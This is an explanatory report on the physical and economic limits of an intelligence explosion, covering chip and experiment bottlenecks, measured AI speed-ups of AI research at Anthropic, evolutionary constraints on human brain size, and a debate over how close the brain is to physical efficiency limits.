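Running AI researchers also takes chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and running those researchers' experiments.

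### Building and tuning chip factories

More chips would relieve this bottleneck, but chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It blamed part of the delay on a shortage of skilled workers. AI could help with such shortages by training or directing less experienced people, but construction and equipment delivery would still take time.

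Once a chip factory is built, it still needs tuning. An advanced silicon wafer takes roughly three months to pass through hundreds of manufacturing steps. An engineer who changes an early step and can judge the result only from finished chips can make about four attempts a year, each informed by the last, no matter how quickly the engineer thinks. Chipmakers reduce this problem by measuring wafers between steps and testing many settings at once. Better analysis and simulation could reduce it further, and AI engineers would probably help most there.

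Factories also take time to produce more factories. Judging by US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for 2022, American manufacturers add about half as much value in a year as their buildings and machines are worth. Even if they made nothing but more factories, the stock would take about two years to double. Well-run automated factories might do it faster, but the first doubling would still be slow compared with the software doublings that an intelligence explosion requires.

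Research can also stall when other people object. Local opposition in the United States, for example, stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to press figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would avoid most of these delays.

### Medicine and other physical experiments

Waits are even longer in drug discovery. The fall in approved drugs per research dollar that Thorstad describes amounts to a halving about every nine years. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend *Eroom's law*, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. Hartmann cites it to support his point about slow tests. He grants that copies of an AI system could run tests in parallel and pool what they learned, but each measurement would still take as long as before.

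Suppose a drug takes four years to find and eight to test and license. If AI found the candidate instantly, the drug would reach patients in eight years instead of twelve, only 1.5 times as fast. Choosing better candidates could make a larger difference, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could pick candidates well enough that three in ten succeeded, the same spending on trials would produce three times as many drugs. Patients would still wait eight years for each one to be tested and licensed.

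Drug development became less productive for decades, a trend known as Eroom's law, even as the cost of sequencing DNA and of making and screening candidate molecules fell enormously. Researchers could examine far more candidates, but the ones they chose were no more likely to work in people. AI that only generated more candidates would probably have the same problem. AI that predicted which candidates would fail would help more, because failures are the main cost.

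In at least one clear case, thinking has replaced a great deal of laboratory work. Determining a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out over half a century. So AI can sometimes extract much more from old measurements than people did, but some questions need measurements that nobody has made. Anthropic gives the example of a drug's effects over decades of use, which no amount of intelligence can discover sooner.

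### What AI has done for chips and algorithms

AI already improves the computing systems it runs on, mostly in small steps. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

DeepMind reports that its AlphaEvolve system found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's forthcoming AI chips, and made one kernel 23% faster in the software that trains Google's Gemini models. Whitfill and Wu note that the faster kernel cut training time by only 1%. Amdahl's law explains the difference. A saving of 1% implies that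 the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

Google's work on chip layout is more controversial. In 2021, a team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and do it at least as well as human experts. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, later tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques and commercial software usually did at least as well. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had skipped the step in which the system practises on other chips, and had used far less computing power than the original work. Google says it has used the method in several generations of its own chips, which is good evidence that the layouts work but doesn't show that they beat the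 best alternative. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the designs are confidential.

Newer models are much better at this kind of optimisation when the goal is clear. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3-fold on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic took these measurements itself and warns against treating them as speed-ups in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code was.

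*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that gains of this kind will come in "growth spurts". Suppose training has two necessary stages and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency A then depends on the efficiency of each stage:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the stages start out equally efficient and AI makes the second one infinitely fast, A only doubles. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the first stage too. A single stage may also have little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's peak capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help first with tasks that have quick automatic tests, such as speeding up kernels, and later with designing new kinds of network, where a fair test may need a large training run.

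### Is AI development speeding up?

Anthropic has published the most evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. The company reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

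It also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. These figures are also self-reported, and they measure who does the work, not how fast the research advances.

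*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether such gains are large enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on this scale. If the returns to research, r, are about 1, acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research productivity, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

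Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI made staff 4 times as productive over that period, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. The paper calls this calculation very rough. It concludes from it that the feedback loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends a good deal on how fast algorithms are improving. The paper assumes a 3-fold gain each year. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold, with the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so Anthropic's 9% would be enough. But if AI had made Anthropic's staff only twice as productive, each point would be worth about 4%, which is too little at either rate of improvement. Technical workers in a broader survey reported gains ranging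 from 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

The first detailed outside check came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR studied Anthropic between August and October, with access to internal data, unreleased models' test scores and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research and development.

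This is better evidence than a staff survey, but it has weaknesses. METR used Anthropic's own index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually fast on those. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look like an acceleration. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to know by exactly how much.

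METR's figure is far below what some employees believed. In informal polls in October, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. If they were right and the company as a whole moved 1.9 times faster, Amdahl's law would imply that AI had left about half of the work unaffected. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the 12 compares working with AI to working without it, while the 1.9 compares October 2026 with an earlier period when AI was already in use. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The difference probably comes partly from that and partly from time spent on experiments, reviews and decisions.

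Public test scores show no comparable acceleration across the industry. Both findings could be accurate, because METR saw unreleased models, and one company can speed up without advancing the industry's frontier much, at least for a while.

Even if the 1.9-fold figure is right, it doesn't show whether progress could sustain its own acceleration. For that, the pace would have to keep rising with a fixed number of people and chips, and no frontier developer has held either fixed long enough to test this.

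## Why did humans not evolve larger or faster brains?

With larger brains, our ancestors would have needed more food and would have had more dangerous births or longer childhoods. Their brains would also have needed longer nerve fibres. A faster brain would have needed thicker fibres or more frequent signals, both of which use more energy. Biologists have good evidence for these drawbacks, but they disagree about which ones limited brain size. Fossils show that Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours.

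Natural selection favors larger brains only when their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and the benefit of extra brain volume seems modest. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in people at about 0.4. A larger review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues in 2015 found 0.24. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ability associated with brain size, 16% on the first estimate and about 6% on the second.

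### The price of a neuron

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its resting energy. Most mammals use 3–4% of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes use about 8%, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

The human share is high because we have so many neurons, argues Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. She combined neuron counts with measurements of glucose use in three rodents and three primates, including humans. From mouse to human, the number of neurons rises 1,213-fold, but the glucose each neuron uses varies by only about 40%, with no trend towards larger or smaller brains. The cost of a human brain follows from the average:

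1. A neuron uses about 5.8 × 10^−9 micromoles of glucose a minute.
2. The brain's 86 billion neurons therefore use about 498 micromoles a minute, or 0.72 moles a day.
3. That is 129 grams of glucose, which supplies 516 kilocalories.

A billion neurons therefore use about 6 kilocalories a day. Other estimates for the whole brain are somewhat lower, such as the 415 kilocalories a day in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*.

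If the rule holds, doubling the number of neurons would require roughly another 500 kilocalories a day. In 2012 Herman Pontzer and colleagues found that among the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, women used about 1,900 kilocalories a day and men about 2,600. The extra neurons would raise a woman's needs by more than a quarter and a man's by about a fifth. A woman who spent five hours a day getting food would have to spend over an hour more every day, including in bad seasons.

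Doubling only the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does most of the brain's reasoning, would take about half as much extra energy as doubling all the brain's neurons. This doesn't count the fibres needed to connect the new neurons. The cortex's 16 billion neurons use about 249 kilocalories a day. Each uses much more energy than a neuron in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and contains about 80% of the brain's neurons.

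Six species are a small sample, and the rule doesn't extend to all animals. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues reported in 2022 that pigeon neurons use only about a third as much glucose as mammalian ones. The 6 kilocalories are better understood as the energy a mammal's neurons use than as the minimum any neuron could use.

### Finding the extra food

Orangutans show how little energy an ape can have to spare. When fruit is scarce, females take in about 1,800 kilocalories a day at best and lose weight. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan has about 30 billion neurons, which need 180 kilocalories a day. An ancestor of ours with that many neurons would have had to find another 180 kilocalories a day to support twice as many.

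Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking solved the problem, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Douglas Fox reports that she thinks our ancestors began to cook about 1.5 million years ago. Their brains then grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons in *Homo habilis* to 60 billion in *Homo erectus* and 86 billion in modern humans. The first two numbers are inferred from skull size, because neurons can't be counted in fossils.

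The timing is doubtful, since the oldest well-supported traces of fire at a site where early humans lived, Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, are about a million years old. The calculation behind the theory is also open to dispute. It used the feeding habits of ten other primates, which eat mostly plants, to estimate how fast early humans could gather calories. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* argues that this leaves out the meat and fat that early humans probably added to their diet. That richer diet could have fed a larger brain without fire.

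Another possibility is that the energy came from other organs. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the "expensive tissue hypothesis", which holds that our ancestors' guts shrank and this freed energy for larger brains. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* describes a later comparison of 100 mammal species. After adjusting for body size, the researchers found that mammals with larger brains did not have smaller guts, though they did tend to carry less fat.

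An experiment with guppies supports the hypothesis. Biologists bred some lines of the fish for large brains and others for small ones, then gave them all a fixed supply of food. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* reports that young females from the large-brained lines, which also had smaller guts, grew more slowly. A real trade-off like this may still not appear as a simple correlation across wild species, because they also differ in diet, movement and much else. Such correlations are fragile. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes a reported link between brain size and mating system that disappeared when researchers accounted for how the animals forage.

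### Getting the head through the pelvis

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described what he called the obstetrical dilemma. Upright walking favours a compact pelvis, but a baby with a large brain needs a wide birth canal. Washburn thought humans had resolved this by evolving to give birth at an earlier stage of development. A human newborn's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates.

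The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and her colleagues proposed in 2012 that the limit is the mother's energy supply. The foetus needs more energy as it grows, and on their account labour starts when its needs exceed what the mother can sustain, at about 2.1 times her normal resting rate. WGBH's *Why does pregnancy last 9 months* (2012) reports their calculation that a baby as developed as a newborn chimpanzee would need a birth canal only about 3 centimetres wider. Such a baby would also need a 16-month pregnancy, according to Dunsworth's employer, the University of Rhode Island, and even one extra month would endanger the mother.

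The supposed ceiling of 2.1 times the resting rate came from a study of 12 British women. *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) combined 12 studies with 303 women from eight countries. Women's average energy needs exceeded this ceiling in four of the studies, and reached 2.39 times the resting rate in a Swedish one. On average, needs kept rising until birth instead of levelling off. Cordey and colleagues also calculated that a foetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks to push its mother's needs to the ceiling, whereas a typical newborn weighs about 3.5 kilograms.

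This is strong evidence against that particular ceiling, but energy may still affect when some babies are born. Twins and triplets are born earlier and smaller than single babies, well before their heads are too big for the birth canal. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* cites this as a sign that the mother's energy matters too.

If large heads make birth dangerous, something must have kept the birth canal from widening. Washburn's answer was that wider hips make walking take more energy. They put the body's weight farther from the supporting hip joint each time one foot leaves the ground, so the hip muscles have to pull harder. *Testing the limits* cites recent studies that found no significant effect of pelvic width on the energy people use. But Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, reanalysed data from one such study and found a weak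 effect after allowing for weight, height and speed. They point out that upright walking is at least four million years old, so natural selection has probably removed the pelvises that would show a large effect.

They also emphasise the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the organs and, in pregnancy, the foetus. A wider birth canal makes these muscles more likely to fail. In their model, this risk rises gradually as the canal widens, whereas a canal slightly too narrow for the baby can kill both mother and child. The best compromise for the population still leaves a few women with a canal that is too narrow.

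The largest data set supports a compromise of this kind. Xu, Kun and colleagues measured pelvises in scans of 31,115 British adults in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*. Women with narrower birth canals had more obstructed labours and emergency caesareans, while wider canals were associated with a slower walking pace and more prolapse and incontinence. The participants were between 40 and 80, so their walking pace may not reflect how young foragers walked. Pelvic shape was not linked to the length of pregnancy, which counts against the idea that human pregnancies became shorter to let the head through.

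Some other primates have an even tighter fit at birth than humans. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) found that humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but that a newborn squirrel monkey's head is larger than the opening it has to pass through. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16% of infants were stillborn. A lineage can evidently evolve a tighter fit than ours, but with more deaths at birth.

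None of this directly limits adult brain size, because the human brain grows about 3.6-fold after birth. A newborn with the same head size could develop a larger adult brain if its brain grew faster or for longer after birth, but this would make childhood more demanding.

### A childhood spent feeding the brain

A newborn's brain uses most of the body's resting energy. Published estimates range from 60% to 87%, though several cite the same researcher, Holliday. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014) found that the brain's demand for glucose peaks in childhood, when it is equivalent to about 65% of the body's resting energy use and 43% of a child's total daily energy needs. Children's bodies grow most slowly at the age when their brains need the most glucose, and growth picks up again as that demand falls. This timing suggests that the body delays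 growth to feed the brain, as in the guppies.

Slow growth is risky. Suppose 2% of children die each year and a larger brain delays adulthood by two years. Only 96% as many children then survive to have children of their own, so the larger brain has to raise the survivors' reproductive success by about 4% to offset these extra deaths. It also has to make up for starting reproduction later and for the two more years in which adults must feed each child.

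Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik have suggested that an ape with a brain above about 700 grams could not raise enough young if mothers had to feed them without help. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* calls this limit a "gray ceiling", which a species could pass only if fathers, grandmothers or others helped. People do help mothers feed their young, so our ancestors evidently passed that ceiling by changing how they lived. A brain much larger than ours might have required still more help, but nobody has calculated how much.

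### Longer wires

Neurons send signals along fibres called axons. A larger brain needs longer axons, so signals take longer to cross it unless they also travel faster. The simplest way to speed them up is to thicken the axons, but Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width raises the speed by only about 40% while doubling the energy it uses. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the width and four times the energy.

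Most long-distance axons have a fatty coating, *myelin*, which speeds up their signals and lets speed rise roughly in proportion to the axon's width. Even with myelin, wiring takes up more and more room as brains grow. The table shows what would happen if a brain doubled in volume and number of neurons, kept the same number of long axons per neuron, and still carried signals from side to side in the same time.

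| Multiple of the original | Without myelin | With myelin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each axon | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Width of each axon | 1.59 | 1.26 |
| Volume of each axon | 3.2 | 2 |
| Volume of all axons | 6.3 | 4 |

If myelinated axons filled two-fifths of the original brain, they would fill four-fifths of the larger one. That would leave the cells a third of the space they need. The brain would have to grow again to fit them, and this would lengthen the axons further.

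Real brains avoid this by accepting slower communication and fewer connections. In species with larger brains, axons are thicker, but not by enough to keep delays constant, and each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. Neurons that do similar work cluster together, and few axons run between clusters. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, argues that much of the specialisation in large brains is a way of coping with the wiring problem and not a sign of greater intelligence. Having fewer direct connections may also limit intelligence. Studies have found that people with more direct connections between brain regions tend to score higher on tests of IQ or working memory, although one study had only 29 participants and none shows that the connections cause the higher scores.

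Primates have an advantage because their neurons stay small as their brains grow. Doubling the mass of a primate's brain roughly doubles the number of neurons, but doubling a rodent's adds only about 60%. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing tens of kilograms. Elephants have larger brains than ours, but 97% of their neurons are in the cerebellum. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* states that humans have more cortical neurons than any other mammal, but this is uncertain because a 2014 count using a different method gave long-finned pilot whales about 37 billion, more than twice our 16 billion.

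### Noise and the price of speed

Thinner axons would save space and energy, but below a certain thickness they become unreliable. An axon carries a signal by opening *ion channels*, proteins that let charged atoms through its membrane. Heat also makes these channels open and close at random. In a thick axon, this noise averages out, because its relative size shrinks with the square root of the number of channels. It is about 10% with 100 channels and about 1% with 10,000. In a very thin axon, a single channel opening at random can trigger a false signal.

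In two papers from 2005 and 2007, Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated how thin an axon can be before false signals become unmanageable. Fox gives the limit as a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer ion channels would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to operate. The limit applies to axons that use ion channels, not to every way of sending a signal.

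A brain could also become faster if its neurons fired more often. The human cortex uses about four-fifths of its energy for communication. If all of that energy use rose in proportion to activity, doubling the cortex's firing rate would take about 200 more kilocalories a day, nearly as much as doubling its number of neurons. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some of the energy needed to keep a neuron ready to fire doesn't depend on how often it fires.

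These calculations show that improving a brain made of neurons takes more and more resources, but they don't give a maximum intelligence. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of Fox's article, Laughlin says he doubts there is a hard limit like the speed of light and expects diminishing returns instead.

### Trade-offs between mental abilities

Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in a 2011 paper that improving one mental ability can weaken another, so a better memory or stronger attention might not have helped overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already?* summarises their examples.

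The claim about attention has the best support. Stimulants such as Ritalin often help people who have trouble concentrating, but people who concentrate well can do worse on them. Hills gives the example of driving, where too much focus on one thing means missing another. This suggests that attention works best in a middle range. But a drug changes many things in the brain at once, so its side effects can't show that evolution couldn't have improved attention without them.

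The argument about memory relies on post-traumatic stress disorder, in which people can't stop remembering a terrible event. The disorder is a good reason to think that forgetting is useful, but it involves intrusive memories of particular events, and people with an excellent memory for faces or facts don't usually have it.

Hills and Hertwig's weakest example concerns general intelligence. They cite a claim that natural selection raised the average IQ of Ashkenazi Jews, and suggest that inherited diseases of the nervous system, such as Tay-Sachs, may have been a side effect. Geneticists have a simpler explanation for the diseases. The population descends from a small group of founders, and harmful genes can become common by chance in small groups. Nobody has established that carrying the Tay-Sachs gene makes a person more intelligent.

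Test scores also provide general evidence against large trade-offs of this sort. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, whereas strong trade-offs would produce the opposite pattern. Hills concludes that a "supermind" will probably never exist, but a few examples of human trade-offs are far too little evidence for that. The examples only make it plausible that some human abilities are near a useful balance, given the rest of the brain.

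### What the fossils record

The average human brain has a volume of about 1,350 millilitres, about three and a half times that of a chimpanzee's, which is a little under 400. Most of the difference arose in about the past two million years, long after our ancestors began to walk upright. Some of the drawbacks linked to large brains may have appeared before brains grew large. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* concludes that australopithecines, early upright walkers with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, probably already had to give birth to relatively undeveloped babies.

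Brains did not grow larger in every branch of the human family. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, around the time our own species appeared, and its known skulls all held brains smaller than 700 millilitres. A smaller brain was apparently enough for it to survive alongside larger-brained relatives.

Neanderthals had larger brains than people today, averaging about 1,400 to 1,500 millilitres. The largest known, from Amud Cave in Israel, was about 1,740 millilitres, almost 30% above today's human average. Their heavy build may account for part of the difference, and members of our own species living in Europe at the end of the Neanderthals' time also had larger brains than we do. Neanderthal women faced the same difficulty in childbirth. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* found that their birth canals were larger than the corresponding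 space in men, as in modern humans, probably because they bore large-brained babies. So food, birth and childhood did not rule out a brain somewhat larger than ours, but the fossils don't show whether brains two or three times larger could have evolved.

Researchers dispute whether human brains have shrunk recently. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and concluded that brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people had come to rely on knowledge spread across a large society, so each person needed to know less. They compared this with the division of labour among ants. If that were right, selection would have favoured smaller brains once people could rely on others to remember some things for them.

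Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) replied that more than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, which left few from the period when the change supposedly happened. They reanalysed the data and found no decline. DeSilva's group answered in 2023 that the shrinkage was real but that its timing and cause needed more work. Even if brains did shrink, we can't tell from the skulls alone whether people lost any mental ability, since brain size explains little of the difference in ability among living people.

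## How close is the brain to the best a physical machine could do?

The constraints of food, birth and childhood may explain why human brains did not grow much larger, but they don't show how good the brain is for its size. The boldest form of the evolutionary argument is that selection made the brain highly efficient. The brain takes a fifth of the body's resting energy, so selection strongly favored less wasteful brains, and it acted over hundreds of millions of years. If the result is close to a physical optimum, engineers will use up most of the possible improvements in computer hardware just to match a person.

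The brain could be fairly close to the limit on energy efficiency, at least for machines built from ordinary wires and switches. On a mid-range estimate of how much the brain computes, it does 5 to 12 times as much computation per joule as today's best AI chips, and conventional circuits may never be much more than a hundred times as efficient as the brain. But the brain is nowhere near the limits on speed, total size or ease of copying.

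### Cannell's case

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) makes the fullest case that the brain is near-optimal. Part of his energy estimate concerns synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. The brain has about 200 trillion synapses, and each handles a signal about once every two seconds, for a total of 10^14 signals a second. Cannell counts the handling of each signal as one to ten simple operations, mainly multiplying the signal by the strength of the synapse.

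Synapses multiply using charged particles, and as with ion channels, the relative noise from N particles is about 1/√N. Telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) requires noise of about 1/256, so N has to be about 65,000, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle (1.6 × 10^−20 joules), one multiplication takes 1.6 × 10^−15 joules, and the whole brain needs between 0.1 and 2 watts for all its multiplications.

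Wiring adds about another watt. Cannell treats a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each needing about 10^−19 joules to pass on a bit reliably. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of fibre, or 10^18 tiles, each passing on about ten bits a second. The minimum for synapses and wiring together is therefore 1 to 3 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual power as 10 watts and concludes that it is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. At the more usual figure of 20 watts, it uses 7 to 20 times the minimum.

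He estimates that a computer as powerful as the brain could have a tenth of its radius, or perhaps a hundredth, but would be hard to cool. With a tenth of the radius and the same heat output, each square centimetre of surface would have to shed a hundred times as much heat.

Cannell illustrates the problem by calculating that an uncooled brain, losing heat only by radiation, would get hot enough to boil blood. He uses a surface area of 0.01 square metres, but a sphere with the brain's volume has about 0.06. With the larger area, even a 20-watt brain would settle a few degrees above freezing. In any case, the body cools the brain with blood, which has to warm by less than half a degree to carry away 20 watts. Cooling does limit how small a computer can be, but the limit depends on the cooling system. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* calculated that water forced at 100 metres a second through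 fine pipes, with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, could remove 400 megawatts.

### The prize contest

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which offered the money for serious checks of Cannell's physics. One commenter asked how the brain could be near a limit when sending a single signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, plus thousands of ions that the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores its own strength and adjusts it during learning, and that this takes about 8 bits of precision, which requires many particles.

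This answer depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. The measurements Cannell cites put the average synapse at about 5 bits. By the same noise rule, that requires only about 1,000 particles, 64 times fewer than 8 bits would. He replies that the most precise synapses use most of the energy. But he has no direct evidence that learning in a brain requires 8 bits, and he takes the figure partly from artificial networks.

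DaemonicSigil, one of the eventual winners, attacked the physics more directly in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). The post is a reply to Cannell's criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit. It makes three objections:

- Reliability: Cannell charges about 50 times the Landauer limit for a reliable bit. But a computer could in principle recover most of the energy that holds a bit steady, and has to lose only the Landauer amount when it erases the bit.
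- Arithmetic: nothing forces a computer to multiply with clouds of particles. The Landauer minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue one.
- Wiring: moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing.

Cannell replied that brains and all ordinary computers throw away the energy that holds each bit, that a working multiplier also needs switches and wires, and that optical links are too bulky for the short connections on a chip. He agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". That makes them limits of one paradigm rather than fundamental limits. Natural selection may have found nearly the best machine of one kind, but this is little evidence about how good other kinds could be.

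### Are wires already as good as they can be?

Cannell's best evidence was that real chips fall within the range his tile model predicts, which is 10 to 100 femtojoules to send a bit one millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules). If evolution and engineers reached similar values with different materials, both may have reached the same physical limit.

Steven Byrnes explains the match differently in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Charging a wire takes energy CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. A millimetre of on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads, so charging it to half a volt takes 50 femtojoules, in the middle of Cannell's range. A transistor needs half a volt to switch reliably, but the wire itself could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both because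 they are easier to build that way. That voltage is about 700 times what the wire needs, and energy rises with the square of voltage, so charging the wire takes about 500,000 times as much energy as necessary.

Byrnes lists several ways to avoid the waste, such as a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or mechanical switches that respond to a millivolt. Some have worked in laboratories. He considers the physics sound but doubts chipmakers will manage it soon, and he notes that a group at IBM seems to have given up on one version.

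Another winner, spxtr, tested the tile model on a thick coaxial cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reproduces the calculation. One watt of signal fed into 100 metres of the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is a loss of about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the lowest value in Cannell's range. This shows that the tile model doesn't hold for all wires, but the cable is far too thick for a chip or a skull, and small wires may not be able to do as well.

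Gietelink Oldenziel awarded four prizes of $150 for new technical arguments but did not rule on who was right. He began "very sympathetic" to Cannell and ended "much more skeptical", though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. The physicist David Wolpert had expressed similar doubts in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). A neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, and Wolpert expects this to be very far from the theoretical limits of efficiency.

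### What counts as one operation

Comparing brains with chips requires an estimate of how much the brain computes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities. He considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%.

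If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, that is 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. NVIDIA's B300 chip manages about 4 × 10^12 per joule with 8-bit numbers and 10^13 with 4-bit ones. Forethought calculates the simple Landauer figure as 3 × 10^19 per joule, which is 600,000 times the brain's.

That gap depends almost entirely on how much detail of a neuron's behaviour matters. Carlsmith lists several models of what makes a neuron fire, and estimates the computation each would take for 100 billion neurons. The last two columns below assume 20 watts.

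| Model of the neuron | FLOP per second, whole brain | FLOP per joule | Compared with the Landauer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit used in many AI models (ReLU: zero below a threshold, graded above it) | 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 60 million times lower |
| Izhikevich model (simplified spikes) | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 600,000 times lower |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model (flow of ions) | 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 6,000 times lower |
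| Artificial network trained to imitate one neuron | 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | about twice as high |
| Detailed simulation of the neuron's branches | 10^24 | 5 × 10^22 | 1,700 times higher |

If the first row is right, the brain is less efficient than a B300. The last two rows would put it beyond the Landauer figure, which is impossible for a machine that erases bits as it works. Those rows probably overstate the brain's computation because their models count all the work a computer does to imitate a neuron, most of which the neuron never does as computation. Similarly, a computer might need billions of operations to simulate a splash of water, even though the water isn't calculating anything.

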